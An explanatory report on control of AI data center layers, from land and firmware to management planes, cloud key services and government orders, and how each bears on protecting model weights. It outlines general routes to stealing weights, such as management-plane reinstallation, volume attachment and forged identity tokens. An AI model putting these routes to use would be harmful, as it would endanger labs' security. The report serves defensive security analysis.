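# Who Controls the Hardware Under Frontier AI Models, from Public Cloud to Self-Operated Campus

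## The layers of an AI data center and three kinds of control over the weights

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one and then using it to answer users takes very large numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They are housed in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling to keep them running around the clock. The company that develops the model, called the lab, can rent accelerators by the hour from a public cloud, run its own campus, or use one of several arrangements in between.

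Each arrangement gives different people access to the machines. The trained model is stored on those machines as data, and anyone who copies the data has the model. Who owns the building, who employs the technicians and who holds the administrator passwords are therefore both security and commercial questions.

### What the weights are and where copies of them sit

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They embody nearly all the computing, data and improvements in method that went into training, which is why RAND, a US research organization, focused on them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the starting point for much of the later work on the subject. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs the computing power to run the model, which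 the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a description of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Model weights are much easier to protect than ideas because of their size. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which nobody can memorize or pass on by word of mouth, as Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights with ideas such as a trick that makes training cheaper, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Control of the hardware matters for protecting both, but it comes closer to being decisive for weights.

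The size of model weights slows theft much less when the outgoing connection is fast. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, would take about 93 days to send at one megabit per second, a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside an AI data center. Limiting the connection does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

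The weights also always exist in more than one copy. During training, software saves the state of the model to storage at intervals, as checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual backbone as object storage, which keeps data as self-contained units, each with an identifier, and can hold exabytes. To use the model, a server reads the weights from storage, or from a cached copy on a faster local disk, into its own main memory (the host memory). From there they go to the accelerators, which keep them in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. A model of a terabyte or more does not fit into one accelerator, so the software splits it across many. A lab with millions of users runs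 many of these sets of accelerators at once, often at several sites, and each set holds a complete copy.

Encryption protects some of these copies better than others. Files in storage and data on the network can stay encrypted, so they are useless to anyone without the key. The accelerator has to hold the weights unencrypted while it computes with them, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory. Host memory is also exposed unless the server uses confidential computing, which is hardware protection meant to hide data from whoever operates the machine.

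### The layers between the land and the lab

Six layers lie between the ground and a running model, and a different company can hold each of them.

| Layer | What it consists of | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Site, grid connection, substation, any generators | Cut off the electricity |
| Building | Shell, fence, doors, loading dock, guards | Admit people or turn them away |
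| Cooling and electrical fit-out | Chillers, coolant pipes, transformers, batteries, rack power | Send technicians to work beside running machines |
| Racks and chips | Servers, accelerators, switches, disks | Inspect, replace or take back the machines |
| Cluster operation | Firmware updates, system installation, scheduling, monitoring, repair | Reconfigure any server and attach any storage |
| The lab's own software | Training and serving code, user accounts, encryption keys | Load, copy and serve the weights |

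In this report, the landlord owns or runs the building and rents out space in it. The operator is the company whose staff and software run the machines day to day, and it may or may not be the lab.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic buildout, which shows how many companies can share the layers of a data center. Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of TPU systems from Google and houses them in five data centers leased from Fluidstack, a cloud company. Five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct the buildings, and roughly $35 billion of further debt pays for the TPU systems. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chipmaker Broadcom would support much of the chip financing under certain conditions. If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google would do the same for the building financing. Guaranteeing debt gives a company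 no physical or login access while the rent is paid, so it does not make the company a holder of the machines for the purposes of theft. The developers, Fluidstack and Google might be holders, depending on terms that the financing does not reveal.

OpenAI's arrangements divide the layers differently. It leases a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). It has also been in talks to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips, which it designed itself, in a data center that it will lease from SB Energy, which would own the building, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*.

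Cloud partners own "virtually all" of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's main partners in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied chiefly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX, now the parent of Elon Musk's lab xAI, in 2026. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The best figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, so Epoch AI treats it with caution.

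Epoch AI makes the ownership statement in passing and publishes no table of owners to support it, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Some of its power contracts run 20 years, while its chip leases run five, so several generations of machines, perhaps with different owners, may pass through one site.

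The same filing contains plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. "Its own" doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic will own the buildings, since a lab can run a building that belongs to someone else. For one set of US sites, Macquarie and GIC own and fund the buildings while Anthropic pays rent, as Dina reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026).

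Google and Meta, by contrast, are large technology companies with in-house AI labs, and they mostly own their AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI also owned most of the chips in its Colossus data centers in Memphis, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, making one frontier lab the cloud provider of another.

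Ownership is only a rough guide to who can reach the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models through their own services, and the lab may lack operational control over the capacity used for this, as Epoch AI notes. The copies of the weights that serve those customers are on machines that the partner runs for its own business. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have needed up to roughly a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet, and cloud partners' sales of Claude, Anthropic's model, took about a tenth of Anthropic's total computing in 2025.

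### The computing environment in NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson give the most detailed public description of the upper layers in their draft Special Publication 800-239, which NIST released in July 2026 and opened for comment until September 25. They start from high-performance computing, or scientific supercomputing, for which NIST already had a security framework, and ask what changes when the machines train and serve AI models.

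An AI data center can be divided into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, the fast networks that join them and the software for training and serving. The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models. In the access zone, users and administrators sign in, a gateway passes incoming requests to the right servers, and dedicated machines move bulk data in and out. The management zone holds the systems administrators use to set up servers, provision storage and networks, manage identities, keep audit records and monitor for problems.

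The weights are in the storage and computing zones. The obvious way out is through the access zone, and the draft mentions that some high-security sites limit the rate at which data can pass there. IAPS distinguishes the main network from two other routes, the management network and covert channels, which a limit on the main network would not restrict. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them an extremely useful barrier that hardly disturbs legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to that work.

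Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared infrastructure that no party can resolve alone. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected from the operator and other tenants, and the operator must protect the site against malicious code from tenants.

The draft covers the computing environment, starting at the fourth of the six layers. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a parallel effort. Its list of threats includes tampered hardware and disloyal insiders, but it makes no recommendations on doors, guards or repair crews. A lab could follow all of it and still not know who has physical access to the site.

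### Physical access

Physical access is the ability to stand at the machines, open them, or remove and replace parts. It narrows in stages, from the site to the building, hall, row or cage, rack, and server. Each stage has a list of who is allowed in, and different companies can keep different lists. Where the landlord and operator are separate, the landlord usually keeps the lists for the outer stages and the operator keeps those for the inner stages. People whose jobs are unrelated to AI also need to go inside, including electricians, cleaners, fire inspectors, and the technicians who maintain the coolant loops.

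Technicians open the servers to make repairs. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the density of an AI data center, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. When monitoring software reports a fault, a technician goes to the rack, pulls the unit and fits a spare. A large site therefore cannot treat the opening of a server as an exceptional event that a senior person comes to watch, unless it employs a great many senior people.

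The failed part then goes to a shredder, to a repair bench or back to the manufacturer. A disk keeps its files, and a finder can read them if they are unencrypted or if the finder also has the key. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a dead GPU in transit is a smaller worry, though the firmware chips on its board keep their contents. Replacement parts deserve as much attention because they come from someone else's warehouse with firmware already on them. IAPS lists tampering before installation among the neglected threats to servers, cables, cooling and power equipment.

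Some attacks require being near the hardware but not tampering with it. Running hardware emits electromagnetic signals and draws power in patterns, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use these to infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks and notes that outside researchers struggle to test it because the designs are proprietary. A landlord who runs the electrical rooms but never enters the hall is still closer to these signals than an attacker working over the internet.

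RAND interviewed 32 experts and had them help score 38 ways of getting at model weights. Their views on digital break-ins varied little, but their views on physical access and supply-chain attacks varied widely, and they disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks, which exploit leaked signals. This is partly because public evidence is thin. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and most people with a badge for the data hall are insiders of some kind.

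### Firmware

Firmware is low-level software stored in chips and boards that starts before the operating system and runs beneath it. An AI server contains many pieces of firmware, in the motherboard, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators. Nearly all of them handle the weights at some point, since the storage controller reads the weights from disk, the network card transfers them and the accelerator computes with them. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that an AI data center faces. Firmware runs with high privileges, is missed by many of the usual security tools, and stays in place when an administrator reinstalls the operating system or even replaces the disk.

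When a server starts, the motherboard's boot firmware, which follows the UEFI standard on modern machines, initializes the hardware and then hands control to the operating system, which loads the drivers for the accelerators. Each stage can corrupt the next. The usual defense is a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter after manufacture and that checks a cryptographic signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on up the chain.

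Control over firmware therefore comes down to who signs it, who installs it and who can check it. These can be three different companies.

A component's manufacturer generally signs its firmware. The manufacturer holds a private key, and the chip can verify that key's signatures and does not run code without a valid one. The largest cloud companies write some of their own firmware, particularly for motherboards, and so take over part of the manufacturer's role.

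Whoever administers the server installs the code. They cannot change it without breaking the signature, but they choose which version to install and when. That choice gives them real power because postponing an update leaves a known flaw unfixed.

Checking is the hardest kind of control to have remotely. A person at the machine can compare its firmware with a reference copy. A remote tenant needs attestation, a signed report from the chip stating which firmware and software it is running. The key that signs this report traces back to the manufacturer, so a lab that relies on attestation is trusting the chipmaker instead of the operator.

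For this reason the chip vendor keeps a share of firmware control under every arrangement. A lab that moves from a rented cluster to its own campus takes over installing the firmware and has better ways to check it. But the lab does not get the signing key, usually cannot read the source code, and cannot add protections that the chip lacks. Thiergart and colleagues advise organizations to approach accelerator vendors while the chips are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop. As a current example of this dependence, they note that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor, which may come from another manufacturer. They add that commercial threat models for such features exclude physical attacks, so the vendor's protection is weakest against someone with physical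 access to the rack.

A lab that designs its own accelerator can reduce the vendor's control but not eliminate it. If OpenAI installs its Jalapeño chips, it should have far more control over their firmware than over an Nvidia GPU's, but the surrounding processors, network cards and disks will still come from other companies. Anthropic, by contrast, leases TPUs from Google, which designed them and also competes with Anthropic in frontier models. Google keeps the control it has as the chip's designer even when the racks are in a Fluidstack building.

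Firmware can also carry risk from one tenant to the next. According to Guo and Tomlinson, an attack on a server's boot firmware becomes feasible after a successful attack on the server's management controller, or during a bare-metal rental, in which the customer runs the operating system directly on the server with no provider software in between and so has full access to the machine. The operator must make sure that one customer leaves nothing behind for the next. The draft raises a similar concern about accelerators, whose memory may expose remnants of one tenant's data to the next if nobody clears it properly.

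### The management plane

The management plane consists of the systems and accounts that provision, configure, monitor and repair the cluster. It falls in the management zone of the NIST draft. It does not normally hold weights, but it has authority over every machine that does.

An administrator signs in, possibly remotely, and the identity system determines what the account may do. An account with the right permissions can reach the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer in each server that works independently of the main one. BMCs sit on a management network separate from the one that carries the lab's work. Guo and Tomlinson write that an administrator can use a BMC to monitor a server, switch it on and off, change its boot settings and apply firmware updates. The server's operating system does not control any of these functions.

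Because the BMC controls how the server boots, an administrator can also use it to reinstall the machine from a different system image, and the server then runs whatever that image contains. The restart clears the weights from working memory but does not clear the local disks. A reinstalled server usually goes back into service, and if the lab's systems accept it as a normal member of the cluster, they will send it weights as they do every other server. Operators constantly reinstall repaired machines to return them to work, which makes it hard for the lab to tell a hostile reinstallation from a routine one.

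Storage is a shorter path to the weights. An operator provisions it from the same management systems, so an account with the right permissions can attach a volume of checkpoints to another server, or copy it, without touching the machines the lab is using. Encryption prevents this only if the lab keeps the keys out of reach of the operator's administrators. RAND's list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Such copies are easiest to make through the management plane, often as backups made in good faith.

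Control of the management zone is broader than it looks because the zone also holds the identity system, the monitoring and the logs. Someone whose account can grant permissions can add the ones they lack. An administrator with enough rights may be able to edit the record of what they did, so RAND calls for hardware protection for monitoring logs in its more demanding security levels.

Providers differ in how much of the management plane they share with customers. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's operating system and can read its memory unless special protection is in place. Bare metal removes that layer, but the provider normally still controls the BMC, the storage service and the network configuration, so a lab can infer little from the term "bare metal" about who can reconfigure the server.

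The management plane gives remote access to thousands of machines at once, while a technician with physical access reaches one rack at a time and may appear on camera. An administrator's script can reach a whole cluster before anyone checks a log. One kind of control can also lead to another. Someone at the rack may be able to connect to the management hardware, someone with the management plane can install firmware, and compromised firmware can undermine the software that restricts both kinds of access. A contract doesn't fully determine who has this control, because an outsider who exploits a weakness in a BMC gains the operator's powers without its obligations. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found such weaknesses, ranging from leaked credentials to full remote access through insecure interfaces.

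The draft makes sensible, general recommendations to verify every request regardless of origin, anchor servers in a hardware root of trust, use confidential computing, and require human approval for critical actions. On rented hardware, the operator carries out most of these measures, and the lab has to either trust that they are in place or verify it.

### Five security levels

The usual standard for such protections is RAND's set of five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateur attempts, including hobbyist hacking and untargeted mass attacks. SL2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals who make a moderate effort. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, the kind that top institutions can carry out more than 100 times a year.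 SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would thwart most of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe this last attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

RAND lists minimum measures for each security level, and each list includes the measures from the levels below it. Cloud providers' ordinary data centers meet the physical requirements for SL1. SL2 adds guards and a visitor log, SL3 adds regular searches for intruders and unauthorized devices, SL4 bans devices near the weights, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters. RAND presents the lists as rough benchmarks rather than a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker,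 while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND itself thought nobody could yet reach SL5.

Labs do not publish which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights from the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs had about finished SL2 and were moving into SL3. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, the labs are at the step where the choice of operator starts to matter most. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and includes them at SL3. On rented hardware, insiders include the operator's technicians and administrators, whom the lab did not hire and may not be able to name.

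## Public cloud

In the public cloud, a provider rents servers from a shared pool to many customers through the same software interface. The lab employs none of the people who enter the building or repair the machines, and it controls the hardware only by sending commands from its account to the provider's software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published enough about its systems to trace one such command until the model's weights are on a rented server.

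### One request, step by step

The request goes first to the control plane, a set of AWS services that create, change and delete what customers rent. These services perform many of the functions of the management zone in Guo and Tomlinson's draft. When a lab requests a server with GPUs, perhaps from a block of accelerator time that it reserved in advance and can neither cancel nor resell, the control plane checks that the request comes from the lab's account and that the sender has permission to make it. The lab decides which of its employees and programs have that permission, while AWS runs the system that checks it. If a thief uses an engineer's stolen password, the lab is usually responsible for what the thief does, because the standard AWS customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, authorized or not, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement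 caused it.

The control plane then places the job on a physical server. The lab chooses the region and can pay for a server that no other customer uses, but it does not choose the building or the rack. Under AWS's service terms, AWS may replace a rented machine for its own reasons, and customers waive any right of physical access to the servers. The lab therefore cannot send its own staff to inspect them, although outside auditors certify AWS's environments. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, the company admits only employees and contractors with a business need, requires them to pass two-factor authentication at least twice before reaching the data center floor, and escorts visitors. It also keeps disks that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them.

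Next the server has to start. Every recent AWS server combines a main board, whose processors run the customer's work, with one or more Nitro cards, small separate computers that Amazon designed to handle storage, networking and management. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the startup order. The main card, called the Nitro Controller, starts first and checks its own firmware. If it finds an unexpected change, the server goes out of service. Meanwhile a security chip on the main board holds the processors and the BMC in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware too. The lab has no part in this process, and AWS, which writes the Nitro firmware, can update it while the lab's job is running.

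The lab controls the server from the operating system up. On a virtual machine, the Nitro Controller loads a hypervisor, software that divides the processors and memory among customers and assigns GPUs to them. Bare metal has no hypervisor, so the security chip keeps tenants from tampering with firmware by blocking updates from the main processors. The lab does not control the BMC either. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Nitro Controller has a private connection to the BMC, which it uses to start, stop and reset the server.

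The last step is to attach the storage that holds the weights. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes this step for an encrypted volume in Elastic Block Store (EBS), which works like a disk that a server reaches over the network. A data key encrypts the volume, and a second key, which stays inside AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), encrypts the data key.

When the lab sends the command to attach the volume, the control plane passes the encrypted data key to KMS. KMS checks that the lab's account also has permission to use the second key. It decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it so that only the Nitro hardware in the chosen server can decrypt it. The Nitro card holds the decrypted key in volatile memory and presents the volume to the server as an ordinary disk. As the server reads the weights, the card decrypts them, so they arrive in host memory unencrypted.

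The lab decides at this step whether to encrypt the volume, who may attach it and who may use the key. AWS's software enforces those decisions and checks whether a request comes from the lab.

### How AWS limits its own staff

With a typical commercial hypervisor, an administrator has full access to the system, including customers' memory. AWS says it removed this access in 2017, when it launched Nitro. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read a customer's memory or read data on encrypted volumes. Staff doing maintenance, even those with the highest privileges, can only send a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates and logs, and none of these commands gives access to customer data. The hypervisor has no command line and no network connection of its own. It also never initiates communication with the rest of the system, so any attempt sets off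 an alarm.

This restriction prevents AWS engineers from debugging a subtle fault on the production server where it appears. If the customer asks for help, the engineers and the customer have to reproduce the fault together on separate hardware. A company that only wanted to advertise tight controls would have found it easier to keep an emergency login, so the inconvenience is some evidence that the restriction is real.

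AWS promises in its service terms that its personnel have no technical means to read, copy or modify content on a Nitro server or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to one (AWS, 2023). That promise does not mention object storage, where labs usually keep their checkpoints. In 2024 AWS said that the same limits also cover data that customers send to GPUs and to Trainium, its own accelerator (AWSInsider, 2024).

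If the provider broke its promise, the lab's compensation would also be limited. The standard agreement caps damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That could be a large sum for a frontier lab, but the agreement excludes liability for the value of the customer's content. Large labs probably negotiate their own terms, which they do not publish.

Nitro does not restrict the lab's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes keeping them out of a running server as a separate task for the customer, who has to build a specially restricted system image.

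The restrictions also constrain individual employees more than they constrain the company. AWS says that no employee can put code directly onto a server, because every release must go through testing, signing and an authorized deployment service. A single insider would have to get malicious code past colleagues, but someone who had taken over the release process would not, nor would AWS itself if it chose to change the design. The lab would probably not notice such an update, because Nitro updates barely affect running jobs.

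### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review these claims. According to *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the Spanish edition of the report, the consultants examined the commands available to AWS operators, how AWS develops and deploys them, and the roles of operators, developers and other staff. They also looked for other ways into the servers. They interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents on an AWS system without making copies.

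NCC Group tested seven claims against the design of the AWS Nitro System and judged that the design fully supported all of them. AWS's announcement of the result (Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*) lists the claims, which include that no employee can log in to the underlying server, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that the system always logs access to those commands. NCC Group also concluded that an operator who abused the available commands could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

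The consultants did no hands-on testing and wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the servers in its data centers match the design. The review left out the wider control plane, the hypervisor, the firmware and software on the Nitro cards, the cards themselves, and physical security. These are most of the components that handled the lab's request in the steps above. None of the seven claims mentions accelerators, so the only basis for the 2024 statement about GPUs is AWS's own assurance.

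The review is good evidence that AWS did not plan a back door for its staff, but much weaker evidence that none exists. AWS still relies on the review, which its slides (AWS, 2026) list under independent validation alongside two of the company's own technical papers and its service terms.

Since then AWS has produced stronger evidence about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to the memory of virtual machines. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that AWS has proved mathematically that the code prevents anyone unauthorized from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume the compiler and hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

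The component is available on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. It does not help a lab whose accelerators are in servers with other processors, or one that rents bare metal, which has no hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes extending the proofs to the management of PCI devices, which matters for AI because accelerators usually connect to the server as PCI devices.

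### What customer-managed keys protect

Large cloud providers encrypt stored data by default with keys they manage. A customer can instead create and manage its own key in the provider's key service. According to AWS documentation, such a key protects the data on an EBS volume, the traffic between the volume and the server, and any snapshots (saved copies) of the volume. Someone who steals a disk or copies a snapshot into another account cannot read the data without permission to use the lab's key. This prevents much of the access through backups and extra copies that the management plane would otherwise allow.

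The protection stops when the data is in use. The server needs the data key to read the volume, so the key sits unencrypted in hardware or software that AWS controls while the volume is attached. While in use, the weights are readable in host memory and on the accelerators. AWS encrypts host memory on recent processors, which helps against someone who removes memory modules from a server but not against software that reads memory through the processor.

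Disabling the key doesn't immediately cut off access to the data either. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, a server that already has a volume attached keeps using the data key, and only the next attempt to attach the volume fails. A lab that suspects an intrusion therefore has to detach the volumes and shut down the servers as well as disable the key.

To rely less on the provider, a lab can keep its main key outside the provider's data centers, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs encryption without revealing them. AWS calls this an external key store. KMS then needs the lab's device to open a data key, and the lab can refuse. But training requires the weights, so the lab will normally allow it, and AWS's machines will then hold a readable copy of the weights as before.

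The lab can also encrypt files in its own operating system before they reach the Nitro card. AWS's storage systems then never handle readable weights, but the key for this extra layer is in the memory of the same rented server.

### The stolen Microsoft key

All of these checks depend on the provider being able to tell a real customer from an impostor. Microsoft failed to do this in a 2023 incident. The incident involved email rather than AI, but the same kind of identity system also protects rented computing. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

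When a user signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Other services check the signature before letting the holder in. Anyone with the key can forge tokens for any user it covers. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

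Several failures made an old consumer key so powerful:

- Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, although it had automated the process for business customers. In 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing them altogether. The 2016 key was due to retire in March 2021 and stayed valid.
- No automatic alert told the responsible teams that an active key had grown old.
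- A consumer key should not have opened business accounts. Microsoft had set up a common list of valid keys for both systems because customers asked for one, but it had not adequately updated the software that its services used to tell the two kinds apart. Exchange Online, its hosted email service, therefore accepted business passes signed with the consumer key.

With the key and this flaw, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

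The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023, and the next day a custom alert it had written went off several times. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft sold only with a premium license, so customers on cheaper plans could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24.

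When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later, neither it nor Microsoft knew how the group had got the key, although Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon found that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

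The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, and searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has produced no specific evidence. The Board judged that the 2023 intrusion was preventable, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

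A forged identity would seriously threaten weights on any cloud, although the Board did not report that the group reached any customer's rented servers, and AWS uses a different identity system. An attacker who could pass as a lab's administrator would have that administrator's permissions, probably including permission to attach volumes and use the lab's keys. Limits on the provider's staff would not help, because the attacker would look like the customer. The lab would need its own monitoring, as the State Department had, and the provider would have to supply the logs. Customers also cannot easily judge the risk in advance, because cloud providers do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help.

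### Government orders

A government can also get at data by ordering the provider to hand it over. The best-known US law on this, the CLOUD Act, requires a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customer content in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the content is inside or outside the United States. An American lab can receive an order directly, but using a public cloud adds a second company that can receive one, possibly without the lab's knowledge. AWS commits in its standard agreement to disclose content only as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order, and to notify the customer unless that would be unlawful.

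Rogers (2025) explains in *Key players*, an analysis for the data center research firm Uptime Institute, that how much a provider can hand over depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the provider manages the keys, it can decrypt the data, so an order can require it to do so. Rogers thinks the same is true of customer-managed keys in the provider's own key service, because the keys are still on the provider's infrastructure. If the customer has a dedicated hardware security module inside the provider's data center, the provider controls the device but not its contents, so the data may be out of reach. Keeping the module outside the provider's data center gives the most protection.

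AWS says its staff cannot see customers' keys in KMS. That doesn't necessarily contradict Rogers, since a service can use a key that no employee can read, and the dispute is over whether that use amounts to control. Rogers cites no court ruling on this and says the analysis is not legal advice.

It is also unclear what an order could achieve against weights that are in use. If AWS's description of Nitro is right, the company has no existing tool for copying them from a running server, and the CLOUD Act provision that Rogers quotes requires disclosure but does not mention building new tools. However, a government may be able to do damage without a copy, because the standard agreement lets AWS end a customer's service immediately, on notice, to comply with "requests of governmental entities". This is a looser condition than the binding order it requires before disclosing content.

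Rogers notes that landlords who supply only space, power and cooling are typically outside the CLOUD Act because they do not provide remote computing or manage their tenants' data. Such a landlord has no account on the servers and no keys, so it has nothing to disclose. A court can still authorize officers to enter the building and seize the machines, and the landlord may have to open the door. If the lab encrypted the disks properly, the officers could not read them without the lab's keys. A landlord that also manages its tenants' data, for example through a managed service, may come under the Act.

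## Dedicated regions and campuses run by a hyperscaler

Some customers do not want to share a public cloud with strangers, and the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, sell them machines set apart for their use. A hyperscaler may build a campus mainly for one AI lab, run an isolated region for government work, or install its equipment in the customer's own building. Its staff and software run the machines in every case, but the arrangements differ in who guards the door and who can reach the machines from a distance. For Amazon's versions, the division looks like this:

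| | Building | Racks | Firmware | Administrator accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus for one lab (Project Rainier) | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, which also designed the AI chips, and parts suppliers | Amazon for the machines, Anthropic for its own cloud accounts |
| Isolated government region (AWS Secret and Top Secret) | Amazon runs the site and its security | Amazon | Amazon and chip vendors | Amazon's cleared staff for the machines, agencies for their own cloud accounts |
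| Equipment in the customer's building (AWS AI Factories) | The customer or its landlord | Amazon | Amazon and chip vendors | Amazon for the machines, the customer for its own cloud accounts |

### A campus for one lab

Project Rainier is a group of data centers that Amazon runs mainly for Anthropic. It went into use in 2025 with nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, less than a year after Amazon announced it. The sites are in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to a source quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips and had committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, in exchange for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity.

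Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 18 buildings running by October 2026, with about a gigawatt of power for the computers and total computing capacity equal to roughly 818,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user, and expects another 14 buildings in 2028. It also lists Amazon as the owner of the chips at two Mississippi sites, in *Amazon Ridgeland* and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, but Anthropic's use of those chips is only a guess.

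Anthropic gets the same kind of service at Rainier as in the public cloud, but much more of it. The basic unit is an UltraServer, which is four servers of 16 chips each, connected by fast cables. A second network connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. Amazon calls the full system an "EC2 UltraCluster", and EC2 is the ordinary AWS service for renting servers. Requests therefore probably follow the same steps as in the public cloud, with Anthropic sending commands from its account and AWS's control plane and Nitro hardware carrying them out.

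Dedicated hardware removes some threats. On a server that has only ever had one customer, no other customer can break out of a virtual machine, and no previous one can have left altered firmware behind. How far this holds at Rainier depends on how exclusive Anthropic's use is. Amazon describes Anthropic as a partner running workloads there, which doesn't rule out other customers.

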